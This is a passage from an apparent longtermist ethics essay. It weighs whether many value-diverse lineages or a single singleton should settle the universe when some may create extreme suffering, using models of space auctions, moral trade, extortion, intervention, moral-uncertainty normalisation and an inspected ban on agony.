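Even human easygoers might not stay easygoing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* argues that very rich people soon satisfy the desires that have a limit, so any desire without a limit, however weak, will determine most of their spending.

Such a desire need not be altruistic. Someone might want a thousand more blissful copies of herself, galaxies to collect, or larger works of art than her neighbour has. *Convergence and Compromise* offers weak evidence that wealth doesn't turn people into altruists. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

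The opposing case is that some desires level off. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers an actor whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources. If the total grows from 1 unit to 1,000 and the actor starts with half a unit, its satisfaction rises by 6.9 if it ends up with 500 units and by 7.5 if it ends up with 900, so it has little reason to fight or outbid anyone for the extra 400. Forethought adds that people with such preferences would avoid the gamble of buying distant galaxies that aliens may already have taken, and so would probably sell most of their resources to people whose desires have no limit.

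But people today often behave as if they spent a fixed fraction of their budget on each kind of good, whatever its price. That habit alone could greatly shrink the share that bodhisattvas win at the auction. Suppose there are 10,000 equally rich lineages: one bodhisattva, one rival, and the rest easygoers who each spend 1% of their wealth on distant space. Together the easygoers spend about as much as 100 ambitious lineages would, and the bodhisattva's share drops from a half to about 1%.

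Forethought also guesses that if one in N people is an altruist, then about ten in N people with roughly linear preferences are altruists. This implies that around a tenth of all people have linear preferences, so rivals could far outnumber bodhisattvas. If q is one in ten and the other rates are as before, the value levels off after about 30 lineages, at 0.001 for a k of 1 and −0.009 for a k of 1,000. Rivals leave fewer resources for torturers as well as for bodhisattvas, so someone with a very high k should prefer a future with rivals to one without them.

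However, this assumes that rivals' use of space is neutral, and with so many rivals, a little suffering in each one's domain adds up. Suppose one rival in ten runs its projects with workers whose suffering is a thousandth of the maximum its domain could hold. This lowers the break-even k only from 100 to 99 if q is one in 10,000, but to about 9 if q is one in ten. By-product suffering contributed little to the expected total when lineages kept equal shares, but in this version of the auction it contributes ten times as much as deliberate cruelty. I think the assumption of neutrality is the most serious weakness in the simple model. Whether someone should want more lineages may depend more on how the common, indifferent rivals treat their workers than on the rare torturers.

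### If value has a ceiling

Forethought assumes the correct moral view is linear, but finds it plausible that value has diminishing returns, and thinks this would probably strengthen the case for diversity. If a small share of the universe is enough for a nearly perfect future, whether at least one bodhisattva exists matters far more than how many rivals bid against it.

That reasoning is right as long as the bad lineages only waste their space. But suppose goods and bads have separate limits, a single ambitious lineage is enough to reach either one, and only the bodhisattvas' use of space is truly good. The expected value then has the same form as it did under equal shares:

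(1 − t)^N − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in 10,000 and t at one in a million, this peaks at about 0.95 with around 46,500 lineages and falls to 0.37 with a million. On this view, a lineage that produces suffering limits the best number of lineages in much the same way as a destroyer does, because it can cancel the value of the whole future even if it never touches anyone else's domain.

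## Trade, threats and intervention between lineages

Apart from the auction of distant space, the lineages have so far left one another alone. If they can communicate, a lineage that hates suffering might pay the tenth to stop, or might try to stop it by force. The tenth might also threaten to cause worse suffering unless the others give it what it wants.

### Paying a lineage to avoid suffering

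*Moral trade* is a deal that at least one party makes because she thinks it will improve the world. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling in exchange for Annie no longer littering. One side can also pay the other, as when someone buys a caged bird to set it free.

The biggest gains come when two views are *resource-compatible*, meaning the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even if the use one view favours is mostly worthless according to the other. A hedonist who wants only bliss and a philosopher who mainly wants wisdom could fill a shared galaxy with beings who are both blissful and wise. Each would get nearly everything she wanted from the whole galaxy, rather than the half she would get by splitting it.

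By-product suffering is a promising subject for trade because the lineage that causes it doesn't want it. Suppose the tenth lineage uses half its domain to run workers that suffer at a tenth of the maximum intensity, which amounts to 0.05 domains of agony. Painless workers would cut its output by 1%, so it will switch in return for about 0.01 domains of extra resources. For a neighbour with a k of 1, preventing the suffering is worth 0.05 domains of flourishing, so both sides gain from any transfer between about 0.01 and 0.05 domains.

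In general, the deal is worth making when k × q × e exceeds the seller's cost as a share of its domain, where q × e is the suffering as a share of the maximum. In the earlier illustration, q × e was only 0.001 for by-product suffering, so at a cost of 1%, the buyer's k would have to exceed 10. A symmetric thinker might therefore decline to pay for painless workers even if trillions were suffering, because the same resources could support an even larger number of flourishing lives.

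Forethought is hopeful that a minority who care about digital minds could greatly improve those minds' welfare through such deals, as long as the majority don't much mind. Having many lineages makes it more likely that this minority exists. Suppose one lineage in a hundred would pay to prevent suffering, and all the others use workers like those in the example. A thousand lineages would include about ten buyers and 990 sellers. At the lowest possible price, paying every seller to switch would remove 49.5 domains' worth of agony but cost the buyers nearly everything they owned.

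Offering a lineage resources to stop works much less well when suffering is its goal. If the tenth lineage wants as much agony as possible and nothing else, it would use any resources it received to create more, so no offer would make it stop. But suppose it also likes monuments, and a domain full of them satisfies it 60% as well as a domain of agony. It would then need 1.67 domains of monuments to give up agony, so the other lineages would have to hand over 0.67 of a domain. With a k of 1, this raises the total for the ten-lineage world from 8 to 8.33. If monuments satisfy it only 10% as well, it needs all ten domains. The others would have to surrender everything, which is an improvement only for someone whose k is above 9.

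Whether a lineage would accept a substitute for real agony also depends on why it wants agony. One that enjoys watching torture might accept actors that scream convincingly but feel nothing, while one that wants wrongdoers to get what they deserve would object that nobody was being punished.

Forethought mostly imagines this bargaining as a trade in claims to distant galaxies before anyone has reached them. That is also the best time to secure a promise not to create suffering, because the group making it hasn't left yet. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, proposes such a bargain. He thinks space settlement is more likely to increase suffering than reduce it, but many other people care a lot about humanity's spread. He therefore suggests that people who want to reduce suffering let the others pursue their plans in exchange for stronger safeguards.

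A singleton that cares even slightly about its workers doesn't need trade to prevent their suffering, since it can switch to painless workers whenever that takes few resources. If it doesn't care, no outsider has anything to offer it. Its subjects might object, but they would be bargaining with an authority that already controls all the resources.

### Sorting values by distance

In *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo describes a very successful trade that divides space much as the auction did. The region around Earth is used for people's "mundane" values, such as raising children and partying at the weekend, and the distant galaxies are used for their "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing. Near Earth, people would still drive to school and go to work, but without factory farms or extreme poverty. Further out, life would become steadily stranger, until the outermost regions might hold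 only matter arranged to satisfy our values as efficiently as possible.

A worked example shows how much both sides could gain. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values and y the share of distant resources that does. Each side cares a hundred times as much about its favourite kind:

- Mundane satisfaction = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)
- Exotic satisfaction = x + 100y

If they split everything equally, each side gets 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100. Two standard theories of bargaining lead to the second division, one by maximising the product of the gains and the other by equalising the gains in proportion.

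Nardo puts the chance of something like a stratified utopia at about 5%. This is the product of a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most, a 50% chance that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence, a 45% chance that those values still call for different resources by then, and a 30% chance that the arrangement lasts.

Sorting by distance does nothing for the victims of a lineage that produces suffering. It might satisfy people who mind agony only when it is close to them, since the tenth lineage could have galaxies they never think about. Nardo defends the arrangement partly with a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", the idea that nobody should look at the best future and mourn a loss. But anyone who cares about suffering wherever it happens would mourn the suffering in the tenth domain.

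### Values that cannot be reconciled

A critic of Nardo's essay objected that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". One person sees the natural world as a pit of suffering, and another thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be a kind of torture. The critic argued that these two can't compromise.

Nardo replied that compatibility is a claim about the values people actually hold. Those who think nature is hellish usually care about the total amount of suffering, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. Nardo had no good answer to the view that any suffering on Earth ruins everything, but thought such views were rare. Nardo suggested that disputes over sacred sites were a more common problem. The critic wasn't satisfied, because nature lovers and people who want to abolish wild-animal suffering both exist, and one group will lose out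 in any future.

Nardo's reply is reasonable for a dispute about Earth's forests, but it doesn't help with the tenth domain. A torturer who always wants more agony and an altruist who always wants less both care about distant galaxies, so neither can satisfy the other by moving further away. Even among more benign views, Forethought thinks large gains from trade are unlikely when each side wants as many resources as possible and has very specific plans for them. For example, two people who each want to fill space with worship of a different god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

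Mutual loathing can make a deal easier, because both lineages may prefer an empty universe to a divided one. Suppose two lineages split the universe, and each values its own half at 0.5 and the other's at −1.5. Each then values the whole at −1, so both would prefer to leave the universe empty, at a value of 0. But a lineage that simply likes agony may not object to happiness elsewhere, in which case it would gain nothing from a pact to leave the universe empty.

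### When a lineage threatens to create suffering

Paying a lineage to avoid causing suffering can easily turn into extortion. If the lineage would have used miserable workers anyway, paying it to stop makes the world better. But a lineage might plan to create suffering only because somebody would pay to prevent it.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of a threat. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If he believes her, paying leaves him with $9,000 and refusing leaves him with nothing. But once he has refused, pressing the button only costs Alice money, so he may doubt that she would do it. If she commits to pressing it when he refuses, she profits on average only if the chance that he pays is above one in three. If she knows he will never pay,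 she has no reason to threaten him.

Instead of using the button, a lineage can threaten to create agony within its own domain, which requires no weapon that can reach the others. The more its neighbours abhor suffering, the more force the threat has, and it has none if they don't care. Someone with a lexical view would give up any amount of flourishing to prevent agony, so she is an excellent target unless she can commit to never giving in. Forethought adds that threatening a specific harm usually gives more leverage than threatening to withhold a good with the same resources.

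Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought suspects that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. If someone does carry out a threat, the loss of value depends heavily on k. Suppose executed threats take up 1% of all resources and create the worst possible suffering. The value of the future is then at most 0.99 − 0.01k. That maximum is 0.98 for a symmetric thinker, whose k is 1, and −0.01 if k is 100.

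Forethought works out how using a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats would affect the future's value if various moral views were correct. In particular, it asks whether the future would still be "mostly great", meaning it achieves most of the value it could have had.

| If the correct view has | The future is then |
|---|---|
| A ceiling on value, with goods and bads counted jointly and bads not weighing very heavily | Probably mostly great |
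| The same, but with bads weighing heavily | Probably not mostly great |
| A ceiling, with goods and bads counted separately and a floor at least as far from zero | Worth nothing at best |
| A ceiling, with separate counting and either no floor or a much deeper one | Probably worse than nothing |
| No ceiling, with bads not weighing heavily | Uncertain |
| No ceiling, with bads weighing heavily | Probably not mostly great |

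Forethought is more optimistic if people can prevent such threats. Trade could then produce a mostly great future on all of these views except the linear ones, on which value has no upper limit. But a lineage that wants agony for its own sake would do the same damage without threatening anyone, so this optimism also requires that no such lineage exists or that it controls very little.

Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in much depth, despite their importance. Very little public work exists, partly because researchers are reluctant to publish when learning about the subject can make threats more likely. The verdicts therefore describe what would happen if people carried out some threats, but don't estimate how often that would happen.

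Law may not solve the problem. Legal systems already punish many kinds of blackmail and extortion, but Forethought notes that none rules out every value-destroying threat. The United Nations Charter, which Reichberg and Syse discuss in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, bars states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence. A lineage that threatened to torture minds it had created in its own domain would not obviously break an equivalent rule between lineages.

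Designing AI systems to be less prone to destructive conflict might help, and DiGiovanni counts research into this among the most robust ways to reduce s-risks. If the founders did this work before their lineages separated, it would protect even lineages that later lost contact.

A singleton with a single set of values has no neighbours to threaten it, which is an advantage. But if several factions control it, each may be able to threaten the others from inside, and a ruler can extort subjects who cannot resist. The singleton might also meet aliens eventually. Nardo cites a model in which this would take between 200 million and 2 billion years.

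### Whether hating suffering attracts more of it

If threats to cause suffering work best against those who hate it, then adding lineages that hate suffering could increase the total amount of it. Participants in an online discussion of s-risks disagreed about this. One argued that almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering, which gives others a reason to threaten them with it. He still guessed that mature civilisations of this kind reduce suffering overall, because they have the power to prevent it and would add little to the incentive for threats, much of which already comes from immature civilisations with little such power.

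Another participant thought it just as plausible that civilisations which hate suffering reduce it, and wanted to keep ours going until we understand the question better. If our descendants found they were attracting threats, they could change course. Someone replied that waiting makes much less sense for people who already care only about suffering than for people who are unsure how much it matters.

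A small example shows why the answer could go either way. Suppose a lineage that hates suffering pays three neighbours to adopt painless workers, which removes 0.05 domains of agony from each. If its presence also leads an extortionist to create 0.2 domains of agony, total agony rises by 0.05 domains. If the extortionist leaves the lineage alone because it knows the lineage will never pay, total agony falls by 0.15 domains.

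So the effect depends on how such lineages respond to threats as well as on how much they care. One participant suggested that people worried about s-risks might do more good by spreading a commitment to resist extortion than by spreading concern about suffering. This seems right as far as incentives go, but it carries a serious risk. An extortionist who wrongly expects the target to give in may carry out the threat when the target refuses, and the victims then suffer because of a policy meant to protect them.

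### Detecting and reaching a distant domain

The other lineages might not know about the suffering. A region full of computers gives off heat, but from far away it may look the same whether the minds inside are in bliss or in agony. If bliss and agony take similar amounts of energy to produce, as Shulman supposed, the other lineages couldn't tell which it was even by measuring the heat accurately.

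Distance also makes any rescue slow. If the tenth domain is a billion light-years away, evidence of suffering takes a billion years to arrive and a fleet takes at least another billion to get there, so the victims suffer for at least two billion years before anyone can help. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, a fleet that sets out too late will never arrive.

Some proposals would make suffering in distant regions harder to detect. Nardo wants "firewalls" that stop information passing from the strange outer regions to the ordinary inner ones, so that ordinary life keeps its meaning and nobody in the outer regions can manipulate the people near Earth. The firewalls would also keep those people from learning about agony further out.

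Inspections are easiest to secure before the lineages separate. Forethought suggests demanding verifiable promises from possible destroyers, and these promises could cover suffering too. Monitors could travel with each lineage and have the power to shut down minds in agony on the spot, which would avoid the delay. This would be an enforced common ban, and every lineage would have to accept some outside control of its own domain.

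Without monitors, a rescue depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If defence is much easier, the nine good lineages are safe from conquest, but the tenth is equally safe from them. If attack is easier, the good lineages might be able to free the victims, but a cruel lineage could also conquer its neighbours, and the domains might not stay separate for long. Nardo expects even a war to sort values by distance, since each side would fight hardest for the resources it wanted most. The critic who raised the irreconcilable utopias thought a war would more likely end with one winner controlling everything. Nobody knows whether technology will favour attack or defence, but people can't assume both that good lineages are secure and that they could easily invade a bad one.

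### Non-interference and the risk of war

A norm of non-interference would forbid lineages from using force in one another's domains. It is an obvious rule for a diverse future because it would let lineages with very different values live without fear of conquest. Read literally, it would also protect the tenth lineage, because that lineage has attacked no other.

But the norm exists to protect lineages from one another, and the victims in the tenth domain never agreed to it. Controlling that domain does not seem to give the lineage that created them a right to torture them. Governments face a smaller version of this problem when another state massacres its own people.

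Any exception to a rule against intervention would need narrow limits. Someone who thinks life under AI management is torture could use a broad exception to justify invading a domain whose inhabitants are delighted with their lives. A lineage that wanted more space could claim to be rescuing somebody. An exception limited to extreme agony, confirmed by independent inspectors, would be harder to abuse, but it would work only if inspectors could get in.

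Even a justified intervention could make things worse. Suppose the nine good lineages spend one domain's worth of resources on a rescue with a 50% chance of ending the agony and leaving the tenth domain empty, and a 10% chance of starting a war that leaves five flourishing domains lifeless. The expected change in value is 0.5k − 1 − 0.5, so the rescue is worth attempting if k is above 3.

But suppose the war would instead fill those five domains with agony, because one side used torture as a weapon. Each of the five would then lose 1 + k, and the expected change is

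0.5k − 1 − 0.5(1 + k) = −1.5.

The weight k cancels out, so giving suffering more weight no longer makes the rescue look better. Someone who gives lexical priority to minimising expected suffering would find that the attempt adds exactly as much expected suffering as it removes, so she would reject it because of the lost flourishing. If the risk of war fell to 9%, she would have to favour the rescue however much flourishing would be lost.

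Lineages that want to stop the suffering have options short of invasion, such as refusing to trade with the tenth lineage or threatening to use force unless it stops. Reichberg and Syse point out that a threat can make negotiation possible by making a state's disapproval clear, and so can sometimes prevent a war. But the tenth lineage could respond by threatening to treat its victims even worse, unless it is already causing as much suffering as it can.

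A singleton can avoid a war between lineages, because it already controls every region and can place inspectors wherever it likes. But its orders still take a billion years to reach a branch a billion light-years away, and if the branch's values change in the meantime, it effectively becomes a separate lineage. The singleton would therefore have to build reliable safeguards into every branch before that branch leaves. If the singleton wants the suffering, there is no other lineage to intervene.

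## Choosing a policy while unsure how much suffering counts

Elena has to choose how lineages will share the universe, and she doesn't know what her k should be. She thinks a symmetric view is quite likely, takes a much higher k seriously, and can't rule out a lexical view. She is considering three policies. *Unrestricted diversity* lets a thousand lineages do what they like in their own domains. *Diversity with a ban* gives them the same freedom, except that nobody may create extreme suffering. The third is a *singleton*.

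### Diversity as an uneven hedge

Spreading power among many lineages because we are morally uncertain is like buying shares in several companies because we can't tell which will succeed, except that the possible losses are different. An investor can't lose more than she paid, whereas a lineage can produce something far worse than nothing.

Suppose Elena divides her confidence equally among ten moral views, each favouring a different use of space. On each view, one of the other nine uses is a catastrophe and the other eight are worthless. A singleton that follows one of the ten views at random has a 10% chance of making the whole universe flourish and a 10% chance of turning it into a catastrophe. If ten lineages divide the universe equally and each follows a different view, a tenth of it will certainly flourish and another tenth will certainly be a catastrophe.

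The expected value is 0.1 − 0.1k with or without the hedge, so on a linear view the hedge adds nothing. It is very valuable to someone who mainly wants the right answer to exist somewhere, perhaps so that others can copy it. But it is worse for someone who wants no catastrophe anywhere, because it guarantees that one will happen somewhere.

Such clashes can arise even if no lineage likes agony. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention digital minds that run for a single task and then shut down. A total utilitarian could welcome a domain full of these minds if they are happy. On a critical-level view, lives that short may contain too little welfare to count as good, so the domain could be worse than an empty one. On some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, any widespread settlement of space might be a catastrophe.

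*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* gives an example of a hedge that works better. A donor worries that saving human lives might harm farmed animals, because people eat meat, and that helping farmed animals might harm wild ones. She spends one unit of money on people in poverty, four on farmed animals and five on wild animals. In this example, each group benefits in expectation, even on the most pessimistic estimates of the side effects.

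This works because spending on a group can make up for harm to it. The essay notes that under some moral theories nothing can make up for breaking a rule, and a lexical view of suffering creates the same difficulty. Adding flourishing domains can make up for the agony in the tenth only if k is finite, but preventing that agony removes the need to make up for it, whatever the value of k.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that if the donor can add up the effects on all three groups, at least one of her projects must be better than nothing by itself. So she needs the mixture only if she can't put the effects on a common scale. Elena has the same problem putting moral views on a common scale.

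### Putting moral views on one scale

The obvious method is to multiply the value each view assigns to an option by her confidence in that view, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. It requires a common unit for measuring value across the views.

Suppose Elena thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 100. If she sets the value of a flourishing domain at 1 on both views, a domain of agony averages −50.5, so her overall k is 50.5. If she instead sets agony at −1 on both views, flourishing is worth 1 on one view and 0.01 on the other, which averages 0.505, so her overall k is about 2. With the earlier rates for a thousand lineages, a p of 0.3 and a t of 0.01, the break-even k is 30. The same beliefs about k therefore make unrestricted diversity worse than nothing on the first scale and better than nothing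 on the second.

Economists face this problem when they compare preferences between people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, choosing between beer and vodka. We can't tell from their preferences alone whether Alice's choice matters twice as much to her as Bob's does to him, because the unit for measuring each person's preferences is arbitrary.

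Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the unit can matter. They give equal confidence to three views and set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

| Outcome | No limits on value | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

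They compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Treating near-best as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst gives these scores:

| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
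|---|---|---|
| No limits on value | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling only | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −333 |

The −999.3 is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10,000), and it determines the average almost by itself. If Elena divided the rest of her confidence equally between the other two views, the safety-focused option would still win if she gave the ceiling-only view more than about a one in 5,300 chance.

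The problem of *fanaticism* arises when a view that someone hardly believes controls her choice because it puts so much at stake. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot. The robot can save one person it has found in a burning room, or open another room that has an even chance of containing four people. It has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory that scores the first choice −2 and the second −1, and 1% confidence in a duty-based theory that scores them −1,000 and −10,000. Weighted by confidence, the totals are −11.98 for the first choice and −100.99 for the second, so the robot saves the one person, although it is almost sure that this is the worse choice.

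Szabo and colleagues propose either ranking options by their weighted median or discarding some of the most extreme scores before averaging. The median changes the robot's choice. In Elena's case it still favours the safety-focused option, by 0.77 to 0.6, but the −333 disappears. But if she has only two views, the median gives no weight to one she thinks is 49% likely, however much suffering is at stake. Avoiding fanaticism does not seem to justify this.

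### Why other scales reverse the ranking

Elena could assume that something other than the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on every view. The same three views then give the following averages. The units differ between rows, so the averages can only be compared within a row.

| What counts as equally large on every view | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
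| The worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whatever each pair of views has in common | 167 | 1,667 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the first three scales implausible because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using one of these scales would then have had to give the view without limits less than a billionth of its previous weight in ordinary decisions. But it seems strange to ignore a view because we have learned that more is at stake if it is true.

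The last row compares views in pairs. The ceiling-only view and the view without limits both count suffering linearly, so it is hard to see why an outcome containing only suffering should be worse on the ceiling-only view. The worst future should therefore score −10,000 on both, which multiplies every value on the view without limits by 10,000. The two views with a ceiling differ only about suffering, so they can keep the same scale for happiness. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the view without limits and 1 on each of the others, so the upside-focused option wins easily.

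Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a reply in a footnote. Someone whose view set no limit on value, but who didn't yet know what the world was like, would most want influence in worlds where she could create far more value than anyone can here. If she had to save her influence for those worlds, she should have very little in ours.

*Variance normalisation* rescales the values each view assigns to a fixed list of possible outcomes so that every view's values have the same variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that this is the most plausible way to give every view an equal say. Using their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the method makes the two options almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

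The result depends on how likely each outcome in the table is assumed to be. If all four are equally likely, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is about 0.7 on the view without limits, 0.8 on the view with a ceiling and a floor, and 4,330 on the ceiling-only view. Dividing each view's scores by its standard deviation puts the upside-focused option slightly ahead. But if dystopia, the worst outcome, has only a 0.1% chance and the others share the rest equally, the ceiling-only view's standard deviation falls to 316, and the safety-focused option wins clearly. The lower the probability of dystopia used to calculate the standard deviation, the more weight any given chance of dystopia gets when comparing the options.

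Adding or removing options can have a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) finds that variance voting always respects unanimous preferences, but an option that nobody would choose can change how it ranks the others. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences has this flaw, unless one view dictates the result. Under any of these methods, a negotiator could also gain by exaggerating how much is at stake on her view.

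Much of the disagreement between scales comes from the 10% chance of dystopia. If those cases ended in extinction instead, the upside-focused option would score 0.7 on all three views and come out ahead on every scale in the last table. The safety-focused option would still come out ahead on the median, but by much less than the original averages differed.

None of these scales can represent a lexical view. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that satisfy continuity, which lexical views violate. Elena could leave the lexical view out, which would give it no influence, or score agony as minus infinity, which would make the view decisive even if her confidence in it were one in a trillion.

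### A moral parliament

Elena can avoid putting moral theories on a common scale by imagining a negotiation between them. Bostrom (2009), who developed the idea with Ord, proposed a *moral parliament* in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. He called it a metaphor that seemed roughly right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a version based on proportional chances voting, where an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, so even a small group of delegates has something to bargain with.

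Suppose Elena's parliament has 60 delegates with k = 1, 30 with k = 20, and 10 who hold a lexical view and want to minimise expected suffering. They first compare unrestricted diversity (p = 0.3, t = 0.01) with a singleton (p = 0.2, t = 0.001). The 60 prefer diversity and the other 40 prefer the singleton.

Then somebody proposes a ban that would cut the thousand lineages' t to 0.001 but lower their p to 0.28. The 60 symmetric delegates value this at 0.279, slightly less than the 0.29 they would get from unrestricted diversity. But a vote between the original options would give the singleton a 40% chance of winning, so they can expect only about 0.25 from that vote. The 30 delegates with a k of 20 expect about 0.13 from the vote and 0.26 from the ban. For the lexical delegates, the ban reduces the expected share of the universe in agony from 0.64% under the vote to 0.1%. All 100 delegates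 should therefore accept the ban.

The delegates can negotiate without anyone comparing units of value across views. But if there are only two options and a single vote, they have nothing to trade, so it makes no difference how strongly they care. If Elena lets them threaten one another, she brings the problem of extortion into her own reasoning.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests that an AI could simulate such a parliament to decide how to act, which could help keep it from taking any one ethical system to an extreme. It adds that this wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. In the ten-lineage case, this approach would put moral diversity inside each lineage. Every domain might then be a compromise between views, which would make fanatical cruelty less likely but might also prevent single-minded pursuit of the best possible lives.

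### What a common ban could achieve

Suppose another ban cuts t from 0.01 to 0.001 and lowers p only from 0.3 to 0.295. The last row of the table shows the expected share of the universe in agony.

| Elena's view | Unrestricted diversity | Diversity with a ban | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.29 | 0.294 | 0.199 |
| k = 20 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.18 |
| k = 100 | −0.70 | 0.195 | 0.10 |
| Lexical | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

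The ban comes first in all four rows. A lexical thinker who minimises expected suffering would find it tied with the singleton, but can break the tie in the ban's favour because it produces more flourishing. Elena therefore needs only the *weak Pareto principle*, under which an option that is better than another on every view under consideration should rank higher overall. She doesn't need to know how likely each view is or how their units compare.

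Most methods satisfy this principle, but *Accounting for Context* (2026) identifies a class that violates it because they let the context adjust how much confidence each theory gets. Suppose one theory scores the ban 6 and unrestricted diversity 5, and another scores them 2 and 1. If the context allowed Elena to judge diversity by the first theory and the ban by the second, diversity would win by 5 to 2, although the ban is better on both theories.

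Symmetric thinkers, who have a k of 1, will support the ban only if few flourishing domains are lost. For them, reducing t by 0.009 justifies reducing p by at most 0.009, which is 3% of the flourishing domains. With a k of 20, the same reduction in t justifies losing up to 60% of them. If t were only one in 10,000 to begin with and the ban cut it tenfold, a symmetric thinker would give up no more than 0.03% of the flourishing domains.

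The ban also doesn't satisfy every lexical thinker. With a t of 0.001, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of the thousand domains fills with agony. Someone who wants to minimise that chance would prefer the singleton unless the ban reduced t to about one in a million. Anyone with a lexical view would rank an empty universe above all three policies.

If ambitious lineages buy most of distant space, the ban can also change how many lineages Elena should want. In the earlier auction, cutting t tenfold would raise the break-even k from 100 to 1,000, so someone with a k of 500 would switch from wanting fewer lineages to wanting more.

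The table shows unanimity only among the views that Elena takes seriously. A lineage that wants agony for its own sake, or wants to punish wrongdoers without limit, will oppose the ban. The ban therefore has to be enforceable against lineages that never agreed to it.

### Recognising suffering in unfamiliar minds

Enforcing a ban on extreme suffering requires somebody to recognise it. Asking the victims may not help because, as MacAskill points out, designers could build digital minds that never complain. Animals' bodies give us evidence of suffering because we share an evolutionary history with them, but we share none with a mind that a lineage designed from scratch.

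Defenders of the ban can reply that it doesn't have to settle every hard case. It could begin by prohibiting detailed copies of human or animal brains in states we already know are agonising. For stranger minds, the lineages could allow only designs that had passed an inspection, and expand the list as they learned more. This would put the burden of proof on the builder, but it would exclude some wonderful minds whose inner lives nobody understands.

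Mistakes in both directions affect whether the ban is worthwhile. Suppose a test stops 95% of suffering-producing lineages but also wrongly shuts down 10% of flourishing ones. The ban then cuts t from 0.01 to 0.0005 and p from 0.3 to 0.27, which is an improvement only if k is above about 3.2. If the test wrongly shut down only 2% of flourishing lineages, the ban would be an improvement for any k above about 0.63.

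The ban could also expand. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a broadly liberal society might forbid the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or threaten social order, much as governments ban most recreational drugs. Fear of moral error could make a society so meddling and paranoid that the fear itself does great harm.

A ban could be expanded to cover many other things. Moorhouse and MacAskill list moral catastrophes that different groups see in today's world, including more than 70 million abortions a year, widespread atheism, the destruction of ecosystems, and capitalism. Banning everything that somebody considers a catastrophe would leave lineages free to do almost nothing. The case for a ban is strongest when the ban covers only agony that its victims cannot stop. An adult should be free to choose a painful ordeal that she can end whenever she likes.

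### Enforcement without a ruler

Inspectors who travel with each lineage could check compliance, but if they can shut down minds in its domain, they have some of the power that decentralists want to keep from any central authority. If one organisation supplied and directed all the inspectors, it could become a singleton.

Lineages could share this power instead. Suppose ten lineages each send one inspector to every domain, and a shutdown requires seven of the ten to agree. If each inspector is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will stop real agony about 98.7% of the time and wrongly shut down about one in 110,000 harmless projects. No single lineage could use the system against a rival or protect a violator by itself.

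The weak point is that the inspectors may not be independent. Ten inspectors based on the same AI design may all miss the same suffering, and lineages that want a neighbour's resources may agree to report agony where there is none. If the inspectors miss suffering, the result is much like unrestricted diversity. But if seven lineages conspire, the others may face an organised power that they have already invited into their domains.

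The choice also depends on how likely somebody is to capture the enforcement system. Suppose capture would bring a 5% chance that the whole universe flourishes and a 10% chance that it fills with agony. With the cheaper ban, a symmetric thinker (k of 1) should prefer unrestricted diversity once the chance of capture exceeds about 1.2%. The threshold is about 7.9% for someone with a k of 20 and about 9.1% for a lexical thinker who minimises expected suffering. Symmetric thinkers should withdraw their support first because they had the least to gain from the ban.

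Adding a risk of capture to the ban while leaving the singleton's t at 0.001 would be unfair, because a singleton already has all the power that someone might capture from the inspectors, and more. It would also make that lexical thinker prefer the singleton to the ban, however small the risk. Anyone who adds a risk of misuse to the ban should check whether the singleton's figure includes it too.

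### Diversity within limits

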